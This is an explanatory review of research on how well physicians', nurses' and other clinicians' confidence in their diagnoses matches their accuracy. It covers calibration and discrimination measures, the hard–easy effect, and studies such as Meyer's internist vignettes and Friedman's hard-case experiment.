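# Do physicians and radiologists know when their diagnoses are wrong? Confidence and accuracy in medical diagnosis

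## What does it mean for confidence to match accuracy, and how is it measured?

A diagnosis is a judgment about which condition explains a patient's symptoms, and clinicians usually have to make it with incomplete information. How sure they feel affects what they do next. A physician who is unsure may order another test, call a colleague or wait a day instead of starting treatment. To find out how closely that feeling is related to being right, researchers ask physicians, nurses or medical students how likely a particular diagnosis is to be correct. The answer is the clinician's *confidence*, or certainty, in that case. The researchers then calculate the share of diagnoses that were correct, which is *accuracy*.

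In ordinary practice, the second step is often missing. Aiyer, Higham and Yeung point out in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* that nobody may ever learn what a patient truly had, so clinicians tell one another how confident they are as a substitute for how accurate they are. Colleagues also tend to listen more to confident team members, whether or not that confidence is justified.

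Psychologists asked the same question about perception and memory long before anyone asked it about medical diagnosis. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, quote the early experimenter Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy generally rose together but that confidence was "not a reliable index of accuracy". Later research on metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking, has largely confirmed that most people have some sense of when they are right, but that this sense is often mistaken.

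### A diagnosis, a rating and an answer key

*Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* (Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard experiment. Participants work through a set of problems, often vignettes (written patient cases with a known correct diagnosis), and after each one they rate their confidence in their answer. The researchers then compare the ratings with whether the answers were correct.

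In *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* (Yang, Thompson and Bland, 2012), 34 experienced nurses and 63 nursing students each assessed 25 simulated patients in a mock hospital room with a computerised mannequin and a monitor showing vital signs. For each patient, they decided, yes or no, whether there was a risk of a critical event such as cardiac arrest, and rated their confidence in that decision from 0 to 100.

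Small choices in such a design change what the numbers mean. A rating of 4 on a scale the researchers invented means little outside the experiment, whereas anyone can check a stated probability of 70% against how often the person was right. Even percentages can mislead. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020), Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues told volunteers choosing between two options that "0% confident" meant a guess, although such a guess is right half the time. They had planned to subtract accuracy from confidence, but dropped the plan because they could not be sure how volunteers understood the bottom of the scale.

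The number of diagnoses a clinician may give also affects the measurement. Physicians often have a differential, a list of conditions they still consider possible, and some studies let them write down the whole list. A longer list is more likely to contain the right answer, so accuracy goes up without the physician knowing anything more. A list also makes it less clear what the confidence rating refers to, since some researchers ask for a rating of each diagnosis and others for one rating of the whole list.

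### What counts as the right answer

The *reference standard* in such a study is the diagnosis that the researchers accept as true and compare with the clinician's. Any claim that a clinician was overconfident is only as reliable as this standard.

A vignette offers the clearest standard for judging accuracy, because the person who wrote the case fixed the answer in advance. Researchers can check whether a participant gave the intended diagnosis, but not whether that diagnosis was the only reasonable one. Yang and colleagues took their cases from real emergency admissions and counted patients as "at risk" if they had died, gone to intensive or high-dependency care, or needed resuscitation. This standard records what happened to the patient, but patients with alarming vital signs sometimes recover and patients with unremarkable ones sometimes collapse, so a nurse could interpret the vital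 signs correctly and still be scored wrong.

For cancer, the usual standard is a biopsy, but this also depends on judgment, because a pathologist has to interpret the tissue under a microscope. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, compared 6,900 readings of breast biopsies with the diagnosis of a three-member expert panel and found that they agreed 75.3% of the time. The panel members had first read the slides separately, and according to HealthDay's *Accuracy high for pathologists interpreting breast biopsy* (2015), all three gave the same diagnosis in only 75% of cases. When the experts initially disagreed with each other, a pathologist who confidently disagrees with their final diagnosis is not clearly wrong. An autopsy can settle more questions, but only for patients who have died.

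Most conditions have no single error-free test, so researchers often have a panel of experts review the patient's records and agree on a diagnosis. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies that did this. Of the 63 that gave the panel's size, 47 used two or three people. Only 17 of the 81 reported figures on how well a panel's repeat diagnoses matched its first ones or how well its members agreed with one another.

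Panels are also prone to incorporation bias, which arises when they see the information being tested. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* gives an example from dementia research, where experts who know a patient's biomarker results will lean towards them in their diagnosis, making the biomarker look more accurate than it is. A clinician's diagnosis can look too accurate for the same reason. In six of the studies that Bertens and colleagues reviewed, the panel received the treating physician's preliminary or discharge diagnosis. A panel that reads a firmly worded diagnosis may well adopt it, and the physician's confidence will then seem justified.

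The remaining option is to follow patients and see what happens to them. This misses diseases that clear up unnoticed, and it tends to be used for only some patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a well-known trial of a lung scan for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The proper check was angiography, an X-ray of the blood vessels, but only 57 of the 131 patients whose scans looked normal or nearly normal had it. For the other 74, the investigators accepted a year without signs of a clot as proof that there had been none.

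Uneven checking of this kind (verification bias) is a problem in any diagnostic study, especially a study of confidence, because confidence helps determine who gets checked. A doctor who is certain that a headache is harmless sends the patient home without a scan. If the doctor is wrong and the patient later goes to a different hospital, the first hospital will have recorded a confident diagnosis and no error. Doctors who are unsure are more likely to order the tests that expose mistakes. Data from routine care may therefore make confidence look more trustworthy than it is.

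### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. A well-calibrated physician is correct in 80% of the diagnoses she holds with 80% confidence, in 60% of those she holds with 60% confidence, and so on along the scale. The simplest summary is the gap between two averages:

gap = mean confidence − mean accuracy

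A positive gap is *overconfidence* and a negative gap is *underconfidence*. In Yang and colleagues' study, the experienced nurses had a mean confidence of 80.1 and were right 73.5% of the time, a gap of about +6.6 points. The students had a mean confidence of 72.7 and were right 73.7% of the time, a gap of about −1 point. The gap varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of about 16 points among the experienced nurses and 13 among the students, so some of the experienced nurses must have been underconfident and some of the students overconfident.

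The gap can also be zero because opposite errors cancel out, as when someone is 20 points too sure on half her cases and 20 points too doubtful on the other half. To catch this, researchers sort the ratings into bands (50–59, 60–69 and so on), take the difference between mean confidence and the share correct in each band, square it, and average the squares, giving more weight to bands with more ratings. The resulting calibration score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1. Experienced nurses and students had the same median score, 0.048, despite their different gaps. Part of that score is due to chance, because the share correct in a handful of cases rarely matches the true rate exactly. A perfectly calibrated nurse who spread 25 ratings over the five bands from the fifties to the nineties would score about 0.03 on average.

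*Discrimination* is a different ability. It is the extent to which a clinician is more confident when right than when wrong:

discrimination = mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong

Studies use the word "resolution" for different measures. Aiyer and colleagues use it for a person's average confidence when right minus their average confidence when wrong. Yang and colleagues use it for a squared measure of how far the share correct in each confidence band departs from the person's overall share correct. They note that a nurse who gave 100 to every wrong judgment and 0 to every right one would have perfect resolution on this squared measure. Her score on the simple difference would be −100, because she was more confident when she was wrong.

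A doctor can score very differently on calibration and discrimination. In an invented example, Dr A and Dr B each diagnose ten patients, and each gets seven right.

| | Dr A | Dr B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the seven right diagnoses (%) | 60, 60, 70, 70, 70, 80, 80 | 90, 90, 95, 95, 95, 100, 100 |
| Confidence in the three wrong diagnoses (%) | 60, 70, 80 | 60, 75, 90 |
| Mean confidence | 70 | 89 |
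| Accuracy | 70 | 70 |
| Gap | 0 | +19 |
| Mean confidence when right | 70 | 95 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 70 | 75 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 20 |

Dr A is perfectly calibrated on average, but her confidence in a particular diagnosis doesn't show whether it is likely to be wrong. If she asked for a second opinion on the three cases she rated at 60%, she would catch one mistake, about as many as if she chose three cases at random. Dr B is badly overconfident, but the two cases he was least sure of are both mistakes. A colleague who knew his habits could adjust all his ratings downward and still use them to decide which patients to look at again.

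Overconfidence can still cause harm. If the hospital tells its doctors to seek help whenever they are less than 70% sure, Dr B will ask for help once and go ahead alone with two wrong diagnoses.

Some researchers use a single overall measure, the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right diagnosis as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Dr A scores 0.216 and Dr B 0.176, so Dr B scores better despite being overconfident. Fleming and Lau show how to split the score into a part for calibration, a part for resolution and a part that depends only on how often the person is right. Without that split, a reader cannot tell which part accounts for a difference between two scores.

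Researchers also use two more technical measures of discrimination. The *type-2 ROC curve* takes each confidence level in turn as a cut-off and plots the share of right diagnoses at or above it against the share of wrong ones. With the cut-off at 90%, all seven of Dr B's right diagnoses and one of the three wrong ones are at or above it. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right diagnosis carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for Dr A and 0.95 for Dr B. The other measure, *meta-d′*, starts from d′, a standard index of how well someone tells two states apart, such as tumour and no tumour. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the person's confidence ratings if the person judged their own answers as well as the evidence allowed. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the person's efficiency. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 0.7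 means that the confidence ratings reflected only 70% of the evidence behind the decisions.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large sets of psychological data. All the simple ones, including the difference between confidence when right and when wrong, rose steeply as the task got easier. A group of doctors may therefore seem better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones merely because they had easier cases. Dividing a measure by the value expected at a given level of performance, as when meta-d′ is divided by d′, removes most of this effect. But most of the measures work only for choices between two options, so they suit a mammogram better than an open question about the cause of a fever. They also need many trials to be reliable. Rahnev computed each measure twice, from the odd and the even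 trials, and the two results correlated at 0.86 on average with 100 trials but only 0.42 with 50. By comparison, each nurse in Yang and colleagues' study gave 25 ratings.

### One clinician, many clinicians, many cases

"Does confidence follow accuracy?" can mean three things, and papers often run them together.

Confidence can match accuracy in three ways. The first is that a clinician is surer of the diagnoses she gets right than of those she gets wrong. Doctors rely on this when deciding whether to get a second opinion. The second is that more confident clinicians are also more accurate, which matters when deciding whom to believe if two doctors disagree. The third is that clinicians as a group are less sure of the cases that most of them get wrong.

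Confidence can correlate with accuracy across physicians but not across one physician's cases, or the other way around. If three physicians are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, and each states her own average as her confidence for every patient, confidence matches accuracy perfectly across the three. But it doesn't help distinguish any one physician's correct diagnoses from her wrong ones. In a second example, an expert who is right 90% of the time reports 60% confidence when right and 40% when wrong, while a beginner who is right half the time reports 95% and 75%. Both are 20 points more confident when they are right, but someone who trusts the more confident of the two will always follow the beginner.

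A physician may be less confident in her wrong diagnoses only because she knows that rare diseases are hard to diagnose and most of her errors involve them. That knowledge is useful, but it differs from sensing that a particular diagnosis is wrong. To separate the two, a researcher has to compare her confidence in right and wrong answers on cases of similar difficulty. Averaging over clinicians doesn't help, because everyone's confidence may drop on a hard case while the doctors who got it wrong remain the most confident.

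Real data show similar splits. Lakhlifi and colleagues gave French-speaking medical students, residents and physicians twelve true-or-false claims about vaccine efficacy and p-values, so their results concern medical statistics, not diagnosis. Participants were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and those who scored higher were more confident overall. But the higher scorers were worse at spotting their own mistakes, because they were also more confident in the answers they got wrong. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers was 32.5 points among people with three correct answers and 14.2 among people with eight.

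In Yang and colleagues' simulation, the experienced nurses were more confident than the students but no more accurate, so confidence would have been a misleading guide to which group was more accurate. The two groups were about equally good at telling their right judgments from their wrong ones. Confidence varied with the difficulty of the case, but not enough to prevent the common hard–easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard items and less so, or underconfident, on easy ones.

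Researchers can't answer these questions about particular cases from a global self-assessment, in which doctors rate their overall diagnostic skill. Fleming and Lau note that with only one rating per person, no one can tell whether that person habitually gives high ratings or really can't recognize their own errors.

### The research as a whole

*Confidence and certainty in medical diagnoses within acute healthcare* is the broadest review of this work. It is a scoping review, which describes what researchers have studied without grading or pooling the results. *BMJ Quality & Safety* published it on 3 December 2025 (volume 35, issue 3, dated March 2026). In February 2024, Aiyer and colleagues, all at Oxford, searched four databases for studies in which clinicians or medical students reported their confidence during a diagnostic decision, excluding psychiatric diagnosis. They found 48 eligible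 articles in the databases and another 29 by following references, for a total of 77.

Of these studies, 44 used text vignettes, although there are doubts about how closely written cases resemble practice. Another 18 had participants interpret images or traces such as X-rays and electrocardiograms, 13 used questionnaires during real care or surveys, and two used high-fidelity simulation. Primary care was the largest field, with 26 studies; radiology and pathology had four each. More than half of the studies had fewer than 100 participants.

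Only 33 of the 77 analysed calibration. Twenty had no measure of accuracy, mostly because the researchers had no established answer to compare with, as happens with real patients. The analyses that Aiyer and colleagues did find relied on three main measures, and some studies used more than one:

- the gap between confidence and accuracy, in 13 studies
- the difference in confidence between right and wrong diagnoses, in 11
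- a correlation or regression between confidence and accuracy, in 13, sometimes across one person's cases and sometimes across people

They conclude that good calibration was rare, regardless of the clinicians' experience. Some studies found overconfidence and others found underconfidence, but overconfidence was more common in complex cases.

That verdict deserves some weight because it draws on many specialties and several methods. But Aiyer and colleagues did not assess study quality, so a small or careless experiment counts as much as a good one, and they call for a formal appraisal. They also give no average size for the gap between confidence and accuracy. Because the studies use different measures, a 20-point gap in one and a weak correlation across doctors in another can both count as poor calibration. Readers therefore can't tell from the verdict whether clinicians are mostly like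 Dr A, whose confidence is no guide to her errors, or like Dr B, whose confidence is too high but still informative. Some of the missing evidence may already exist, since the researchers in 24 of the 77 studies recorded both confidence and accuracy but never analysed how well they matched.

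## Does physicians' confidence fall when cases get harder?

Physicians' confidence falls when cases get harder, but by far less than their accuracy. In the experiments that allow a direct comparison, the drop in confidence is between a sixth and a third as large as the drop in correct diagnoses. Of the 77 studies that Aiyer and colleagues reviewed, 19 varied the difficulty of the cases, for example by giving the patient several diseases or including conflicting findings.

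### Four cases and 118 internists

Later papers on this question often cite an experiment that Ashley Meyer, Hardeep Singh and colleagues published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2013. They gave 118 general internists (doctors who treat adults for a wide range of illnesses) from across the United States four previously validated vignettes each, two easier and two more difficult.

CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's hospitals, interviewed both researchers and described one easier vignette and one difficult one. In the easier one, a 60-year-old man has had cramping pain in his lower abdomen for three weeks, along with anaemia, weight loss and hidden blood in his stool. Most doctors would think of bowel cancer. In the difficult one, a 68-year-old man has fever, fatigue, aching joints and shoulder pain. His joints are not swollen, but raising his arms out to the side hurts. Many infections,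 autoimmune diseases and cancers could explain these symptoms.

The physicians received each case in four phases: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and the definitive test result. After each phase, they listed one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive result, they also listed any further help they would want, such as more tests, a second opinion, an informal talk with a colleague, a referral or something to read.

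The physicians got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the difficult ones. Their mean confidence was 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the difficult ones. According to *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a later study of dermatology cases, Meyer's team had expected confidence to fall along with accuracy.

If we treat a confidence rating of 7.2 out of 10 as 72%, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 17 percentage points on the easier cases (72 − 55.3) and 58 points on the difficult ones (64 − 5.8). Accuracy was almost 50 points lower on the difficult cases, and confidence was 8 points lower.

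Ratings on such a scale need not be probabilities, however. If 5 meant "no idea" and 10 meant certainty, 7.2 would stand for 44% and 6.4 for 28%, and the internists would have been underconfident by 11 points on the easier cases and overconfident by 22 on the difficult ones. PSNet's *Physicians' diagnostic accuracy, confidence, and resource requests* (2014), a summary on the US government's patient-safety site, reports that the physicians were overconfident on both the easier and the difficult cases, but for the easier ones that conclusion depends on reading the ratings as percentages.

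The list of diagnoses is another reason to doubt that the ratings are probabilities. A physician who names three diseases could give two of them a 6, although only one is likely to be the answer.

The finding that confidence fell too little is much more robust. Even if a rating of 5 meant "no idea", confidence fell by only 16 percentage points, while accuracy fell by almost 50. For the ratings to match accuracy on both kinds of case, a difference of 0.8 in ratings would have to represent 50 percentage points. Nearly every rating of 6 or below would then mean that the physician saw no chance of being right, which is hard to believe.

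A more serious weakness is that the study used only two difficult vignettes. If every physician finished, they made 236 attempts at these vignettes and got about 14 right. That is enough to give a good estimate of how doctors do on those two vignettes, but they are a tiny sample of the difficult cases in medicine. Some hard cases look hard because no diagnosis seems to fit, while others look like a common disease and turn out to be a rare one. Confidence might have fallen a good deal further with a different pair.

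In Meyer's experiment, physicians' confidence fell from 7.2 on the easier cases to 6.4 on the harder ones, a statistically significant drop (p < 0.001). Meyer's team called the drop probably too small to matter in the clinic, and described confidence as "relatively insensitive" to difficulty. Some accounts go further than these results support and call confidence "unrelated" to accuracy or difficulty. HealthDay's *Docs' confidence in diagnosis unrelated to diagnostic accuracy* (2013) does so in its title, and *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) cites earlier research for the claim that confidence is unrelated to both.

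### Confidence and the request for more tests

Physicians who were more confident asked for fewer additional tests, which is reasonable when their diagnosis is right. But when confidence barely changes with difficulty, doctors have little to prompt them to investigate further in the cases where it would help most. Singh told CRICO that "when physicians most needed help, they actually didn't seek it out".

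This is a little too strong. The internists asked for more reference materials on the difficult cases, so they seem to have noticed that something was unusual, but according to CRICO they generally did not ask for more tests or consultations. The link between confidence and requests is also only a correlation. Physicians who order few tests by habit may be confident for other reasons, in which case lowering their confidence might not change what they order.

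Results elsewhere are mixed. Aiyer and colleagues mention a study in which less confident American hospital doctors ordered more tests, but found no consistent link across the research as a whole.

### Back pain, mouth disease and other later tests

Brun, Akinyemi and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Intolerance of Uncertainty and Resource Consumption on Therapeutic Strategies*, tested the same question with 127 physiotherapists, most of them practising in France. The physiotherapists played a simulation game with three patients who had low back pain. The easy patient had ordinary back pain with no specific cause. The medium one had ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and the difficult one had cancer that had spread to the spine. For each patient, the physiotherapists read the history and examination findings, chose what to do next and could open test results. They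 then picked a diagnosis from a list and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

On the easy case, 94.5% of the physiotherapists chose the right diagnosis, with a mean confidence of 75.7. On the medium case, 44.1% were right and mean confidence was 61.9. On the difficult case, 41.7% were right and mean confidence was 62.6. Between the medium and difficult cases, accuracy hardly fell and confidence did not fall. The experts who labelled the cases expected a bigger difference than the physiotherapists' answers showed.

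*Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* (Ali, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) tested 252 people, nearly three-quarters of them students, on seven cases, each with a short history and a photograph. Participants chose one of five diagnoses for each case and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The easiest case was hairy tongue, a harmless condition. The hardest was a facial nerve palsy, where some participants recognised the paralysis but picked the wrong side of the face.

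The table puts these results next to Meyer's, counting each point on a ten-point scale as ten percentage points.

| Clinicians and cases | Mean confidence (%) | Correct (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internists, two easier vignettes | 72 | 55.3 | +17 |
| Internists, two difficult vignettes | 64 | 5.8 | +58 |
| Physiotherapists, easy case | 75.7 | 94.5 | −19 |
| Physiotherapists, medium case | 61.9 | 44.1 | +18 |
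| Physiotherapists, difficult case | 62.6 | 41.7 | +21 |
| Dentists and students, easiest of seven cases | 72 | 69.8 | +2 |
| Dentists and students, hardest of seven cases | 63 | 34.9 | +28 |

From the easiest to the hardest case, the physiotherapists' accuracy fell by 53 points and their confidence by 13. For the dentists and students, accuracy fell by 35 points and confidence by 9. In both groups, confidence fell about a quarter as far as accuracy, compared with a sixth among the internists. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, the confidence of Dutch interns reading X-rays fell just over a third as far as their accuracy.

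Ali, Charde and colleagues (2025), in *Periodontal precision*, asked more than 300 dentists, specialists and students in Asian countries to classify four cases of gum disease under a complicated system introduced in 2017. The share who got a case right ranged from 16% to 43%, yet confidence "varies little across cases". In this group, confidence was therefore almost no guide to which cases people were likely to get wrong, though those with higher average confidence did tend to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.36).

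Confidence ratings can be informative even when they change too little with difficulty. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and students were more accurate and more confident when diagnosing acute ear infections than when identifying normal eardrums or eardrums with fluid behind them. Among the dentists and students given the seven mouth and face cases, each extra point of confidence went with about 27% higher odds of a correct answer, after accounting for which case it was.

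Clinicians also seem to notice difficulty when asked about it directly, though they can evidently find a case hard and still be fairly sure of the answer. The physiotherapists rated the difficulty of their three cases at 35, 49 and 55 out of 100, in the order the experts intended. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) rated the cases they got wrong as more complex than the ones they got right, and said they had put more effort into them. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of possible melanomas on the face, doctors' ratings of a lesion's difficulty seemed to matter more for accuracy than their experience did.

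The physiotherapists' behaviour also changed more than one would expect from their confidence ratings. Only 3.9% opened the test results for the easy case, against 42.5% for the medium case and 44.1% for the difficult one. This looks like a much better response to difficulty than the internists' was. However, opening a results screen in a game takes almost no effort, and Brun and colleagues point out that physiotherapists in France cannot order such tests on their own. Some may also have wanted a scan because they already suspected cancer, not because they were unsure.

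Brun and colleagues also found that more confident physiotherapists chose better treatment plans on the easy case (a correlation of 0.41) but worse plans on the medium and difficult cases (−0.31 and −0.39). They take this as a sign of poor calibration, which it may well be for the medium case. The difficult case is less clear because of how they scored the plans. The best answer was to refer the patient to a physician without starting treatment, and the worst was to send the patient to an emergency department, which 24 of the 127 did. A physiotherapist who correctly and confidently recognised spinal cancer but sent the patient to an emergency department would therefore count as confident and badly wrong.

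### The hard–easy effect

The physiotherapists showed the hard–easy effect: they were underconfident on the easy case and overconfident on the other two. Young Russian adults showed a marked hard–easy effect when answering true-or-false general-knowledge questions (*Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults*).

The way Yang and colleagues defined difficulty helps to explain why the nurses in their simulation showed the same pattern. They scored each patient's vital signs with a standard early-warning system, in which a total above five means that the patient is at risk. They called 17 scenarios easy because the score matched what later happened to the patient, and 8 difficult because it did not. A nurse who applied the scoring rule perfectly would therefore have got every easy scenario right and every difficult one wrong. She would have had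 little reason to feel less sure about the difficult ones, because what made them difficult was an outcome that had not happened yet.

Still, the nurses were less confident on the difficult scenarios. A 20-second time limit widened the difference by raising their confidence on the easy scenarios and lowering it on the difficult ones, but it did not change how often they were right.

Part of the hard–easy effect may come from how researchers choose their cases. Imagine a doctor who knows that she is right half the time but can't tell easy cases from hard ones, so she gives every diagnosis 50% confidence. Half of her cases are easy, and she gets 80% of them right. The other half are hard, and she gets 20% of them right. Over 100 cases she is right 50 times, which matches her stated confidence.

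A physician who is 50% confident in every diagnosis might be right in 20% of her hard cases and 80% of her easy ones. A researcher who studies only the hard cases would find her overconfident by 30 points, while one who studies only the easy cases would find her underconfident by 30 points. Both measurements would be correct, but they would show that she can't tell hard cases from easy ones, not that she generally overestimates herself.

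Most doctors can tell them apart to some degree, and the argument still applies to them. We can write it as

confidence = average accuracy + *k* × (accuracy on this kind of case − average accuracy)

where *k* is 0 for someone with no sense of difficulty and 1 for someone with a perfect one. If *k* is 0.5, the doctor in the example says 65% on easy cases and 35% on hard ones, and the gaps shrink to −15 and +15. They disappear only when *k* reaches 1. Anyone with an imperfect sense of difficulty who sensibly hedges towards her average will show the hard–easy effect.

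The limits of the confidence scale add to this effect. When 94.5% of physiotherapists get a case right, their average confidence can exceed their accuracy by at most 5.5 points, but it can fall short by much more. On a case that 5.8% of internists get right, almost all the room for error is toward overconfidence.

### Does this explain what Meyer found?

The internists' weak sensitivity to difficulty explains part of their overconfidence on the difficult cases. Their confidence changed by 8 points while their accuracy changed by almost 50, so *k*, the ratio of the two changes, was about 0.16. Their average accuracy over the four vignettes was about 31%. A doctor who knew that average and had the same *k* would have been about 35% confident on the easier cases and 27% confident on the difficult ones, which is 21 points too low on the easier cases and 21 points too high on the difficult ones.

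The real internists said 72% and 64%, both about 37 points higher. The hard–easy effect explains why their two gaps differ, but not the extra 37 points. It predicts gaps that cancel out over an even mix of cases, whereas both of Meyer's were positive.

The size of the internists' surplus of confidence over accuracy depends on reading their ratings as percentages. If 5 meant "no idea", average confidence was 36%, only 5 points above average accuracy, and the hard–easy effect would explain nearly everything. That seems a less natural reading of a scale that includes zero, and Meyer described a rating of about 6 as "rather high". The small drop in confidence, however, doesn't depend on how the internists understood the scale.

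There is also a more charitable explanation for the surplus. The internists had never seen these four vignettes before, so they had only their sense of how often they are right about ordinary patients to go on. These cases were harder than that, and the doctors missed 45% of even the "easier" ones.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a doctor sees 100 patients. Ninety have common problems, and she diagnoses 80% of them correctly. Ten have diseases like those in the difficult vignettes, and she diagnoses 6% of them correctly. She is right about 73 times in total. If she can't tell the two groups apart and is 73% confident in every diagnosis, she is perfectly calibrated in her own clinic. In Meyer's experiment, half of the cases are difficult. If she gets 55% of the easier vignettes and 6% of the difficult ones right, she will be overconfident by 18 points on the easier ones and 67 on the difficult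 ones. The overconfidence measured in the experiment was close to this.

On this account, the internists' confidence was a reasonable habit that failed them in the experiment. This would excuse their general level of confidence, but not how little it changed. Before making their final judgments, the physicians had read the history, the examination findings and a set of test results, yet all this information lowered their confidence by only 8 points in cases that about 94% of them got wrong. In the invented clinic, the doctor's good calibration across all hundred patients does not help the ten.

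Additional information may even have made them overconfident. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes an older experiment in which the psychologist Oskamp gave clinicians one patient's case in stages. Their confidence rose substantially with each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly.

If doctors do carry over a success rate from ordinary work, they should be much less overconfident overall when the mix of cases is less extreme. The available figures fit this fairly well. Averaged over all cases, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 7 points for the physiotherapists and about 10 for the dentists and students, compared with 37 for the internists. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, used 50 photographs of skin conditions. Excluding four simple ones used as an attention check, the share of participants who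 got an image right ranged from 7% to 88%. Each image had three possible answers, and the confidence scale started at 33%, the chance of guessing correctly, so the ratings are easier to read as probabilities than Meyer's. Dermatologists were overconfident by 6.3 points on average, residents by 5.5, and medical students, who have much less ordinary work to learn from, by 14.8.

Confidence matched accuracy most closely in *Retrieval-augmented clinical decision support for structured hip-joint disease assessment* (Long, Wang and Yang, 2026), in which 15 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 74 past patients with hip disease from real hospital records. The consultants' mean confidence was 92.0% and they were right 94.6% of the time. The doctors in training had a mean confidence of 74.8% and were right 73.5% of the time. However, 61 of the 74 cases were easy or moderate, so these averages could hide a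 large gap between confidence and accuracy on the 13 complex cases. The researchers had also excluded patients with more than one kind of hip disease.

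## Can physicians tell which of their diagnoses are wrong, and do they ask for help then?

Physicians are usually a little less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, and they want help more often when they are wrong. But they also want help so often when they are right that a request for it is a poor sign of an error. In the experiments where such errors can be counted, physicians wanted no help with between a fifth and a third of the diagnoses they got wrong.

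### Nine hard cases each

Charles Friedman, a specialist in medical computing at the University of Pittsburgh, wanted to know whether it was safe for diagnostic software to give advice only when a doctor asked for it. In *Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (2005), Friedman, Gatti and colleagues tested 216 people at three academic medical centres, with equal numbers of senior medical students, senior residents and faculty internists who had finished their training at least two years earlier. The team wrote detailed summaries of 36 difficult cases, divided them into four sets of nine, and gave each participant one set. The summaries often left out the biopsy or scan that would have led straight to the diagnosis, according to *You think the diagnosis is correct* (2005), a report on the study in the magazine Today's Hospitalist.

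After making a diagnosis, participants rated from 1 to 4 whether they would ask for further help with the case. The researchers used this rating to measure confidence, so a "confident" diagnosis in this study is one that the doctor would have acted on without help.

The faculty got 50% of their cases right and the residents 44%. Overall accuracy was 40%, which implies about 26% for the students. Friedman's team also counted how often confidence and correctness agreed, meaning that the participant was either confident and right or unsure and wrong. The two agreed in 64% of cases for the faculty, 63% for the residents and 78% for the students, and disagreed in 32% of cases overall.

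The students' apparently better result is mostly due to their low accuracy. A student who doubted every diagnosis would have been "in agreement" 74% of the time, because 74% of the students' diagnoses were wrong. Doubting every diagnosis would have given residents 56% and faculty 50%, and both groups exceeded those figures by more than the students exceeded theirs. Friedman told Today's Hospitalist that the cases were too hard for the students and that the students knew it.

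The magazine also reports that confident errors made up 41% of the disagreements between confidence and correctness among residents, and just over 35% among faculty. The rest were correct diagnoses that the physician doubted. Combined with the accuracy figures, these percentages are enough to work out how often each of the four combinations of confidence and correctness occurred.

| Out of 100 cases | Faculty | Residents |
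|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 27 | 22 |
| Right but unsure | 23 | 22 |
| Wrong but confident | 13 | 15 |
| Wrong and unsure | 37 | 41 |

Faculty members were right in 27 of the 40 cases (68%) where they were confident and 23 of the 60 (38%) where they were unsure. They were unsure in about three-quarters of the cases they got wrong. Residents were right in 59% of the cases where they were confident and 35% of those where they were unsure. Confidence therefore helped to separate good diagnoses from bad ones, but about a third of the faculty members' confident diagnoses were still wrong.

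Friedman concluded, "We can't count on physicians to know when they're right". This is fair if it means that we can't rely on one doctor's confidence in one patient's case, but the physicians did have some idea of when they were right.

More surprisingly, these doctors were underconfident. The faculty were confident in 40% of cases and right in 50%, and the residents were confident in 37% and right in 44%. Given the hard–easy effect, we would expect overconfidence on cases this hard. The wording of the question probably explains much of the difference. A physician who thinks she is 70% likely to be right may still want help with a seriously ill patient, and this study would count her as unsure. The result also depends on where the researchers divided their four-point scale, since under a stricter definition of "confident", some confident errors would count as doubtful ones.

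### An earlier and bleaker analysis

The same team had presented a preliminary analysis at a conference in 2001, with the same numbers of participants and cases. In this version, participants listed several possible diagnoses and stated their confidence in each. The researchers counted a case as correct if the right disease appeared anywhere on the list.

The correlation between confidence and correctness was about 0.11 for all participants, 0.12 for the students, 0.10 for the faculty and 0.04 for the residents, whose result could easily have been due to chance. These figures are Kendall's tau-b, a correlation for ranked data that is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the association is perfect. Participants doubted correct diagnoses more often than they trusted wrong ones, but in 17% of all cases they were confident in a wrong diagnosis.

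The journal paper's figures suggest a stronger link. In a table with two rows and two columns, tau-b is

(right and confident × wrong and unsure − right but unsure × wrong but confident) ÷ √(product of the row and column totals)

This gives (27 × 37 − 23 × 13) ÷ √(50 × 50 × 40 × 60), or about 0.29, for the faculty and about 0.24 for the residents. The faculty value is roughly three times the preliminary one, and the residents' value is roughly six times. The confidence questions may account for the difference, because being sure of one disease on a list is not the same as feeling able to manage the case alone. A reader who sees only the figure of 0.1 will underestimate how well the doctors could tell which of their diagnoses were wrong.

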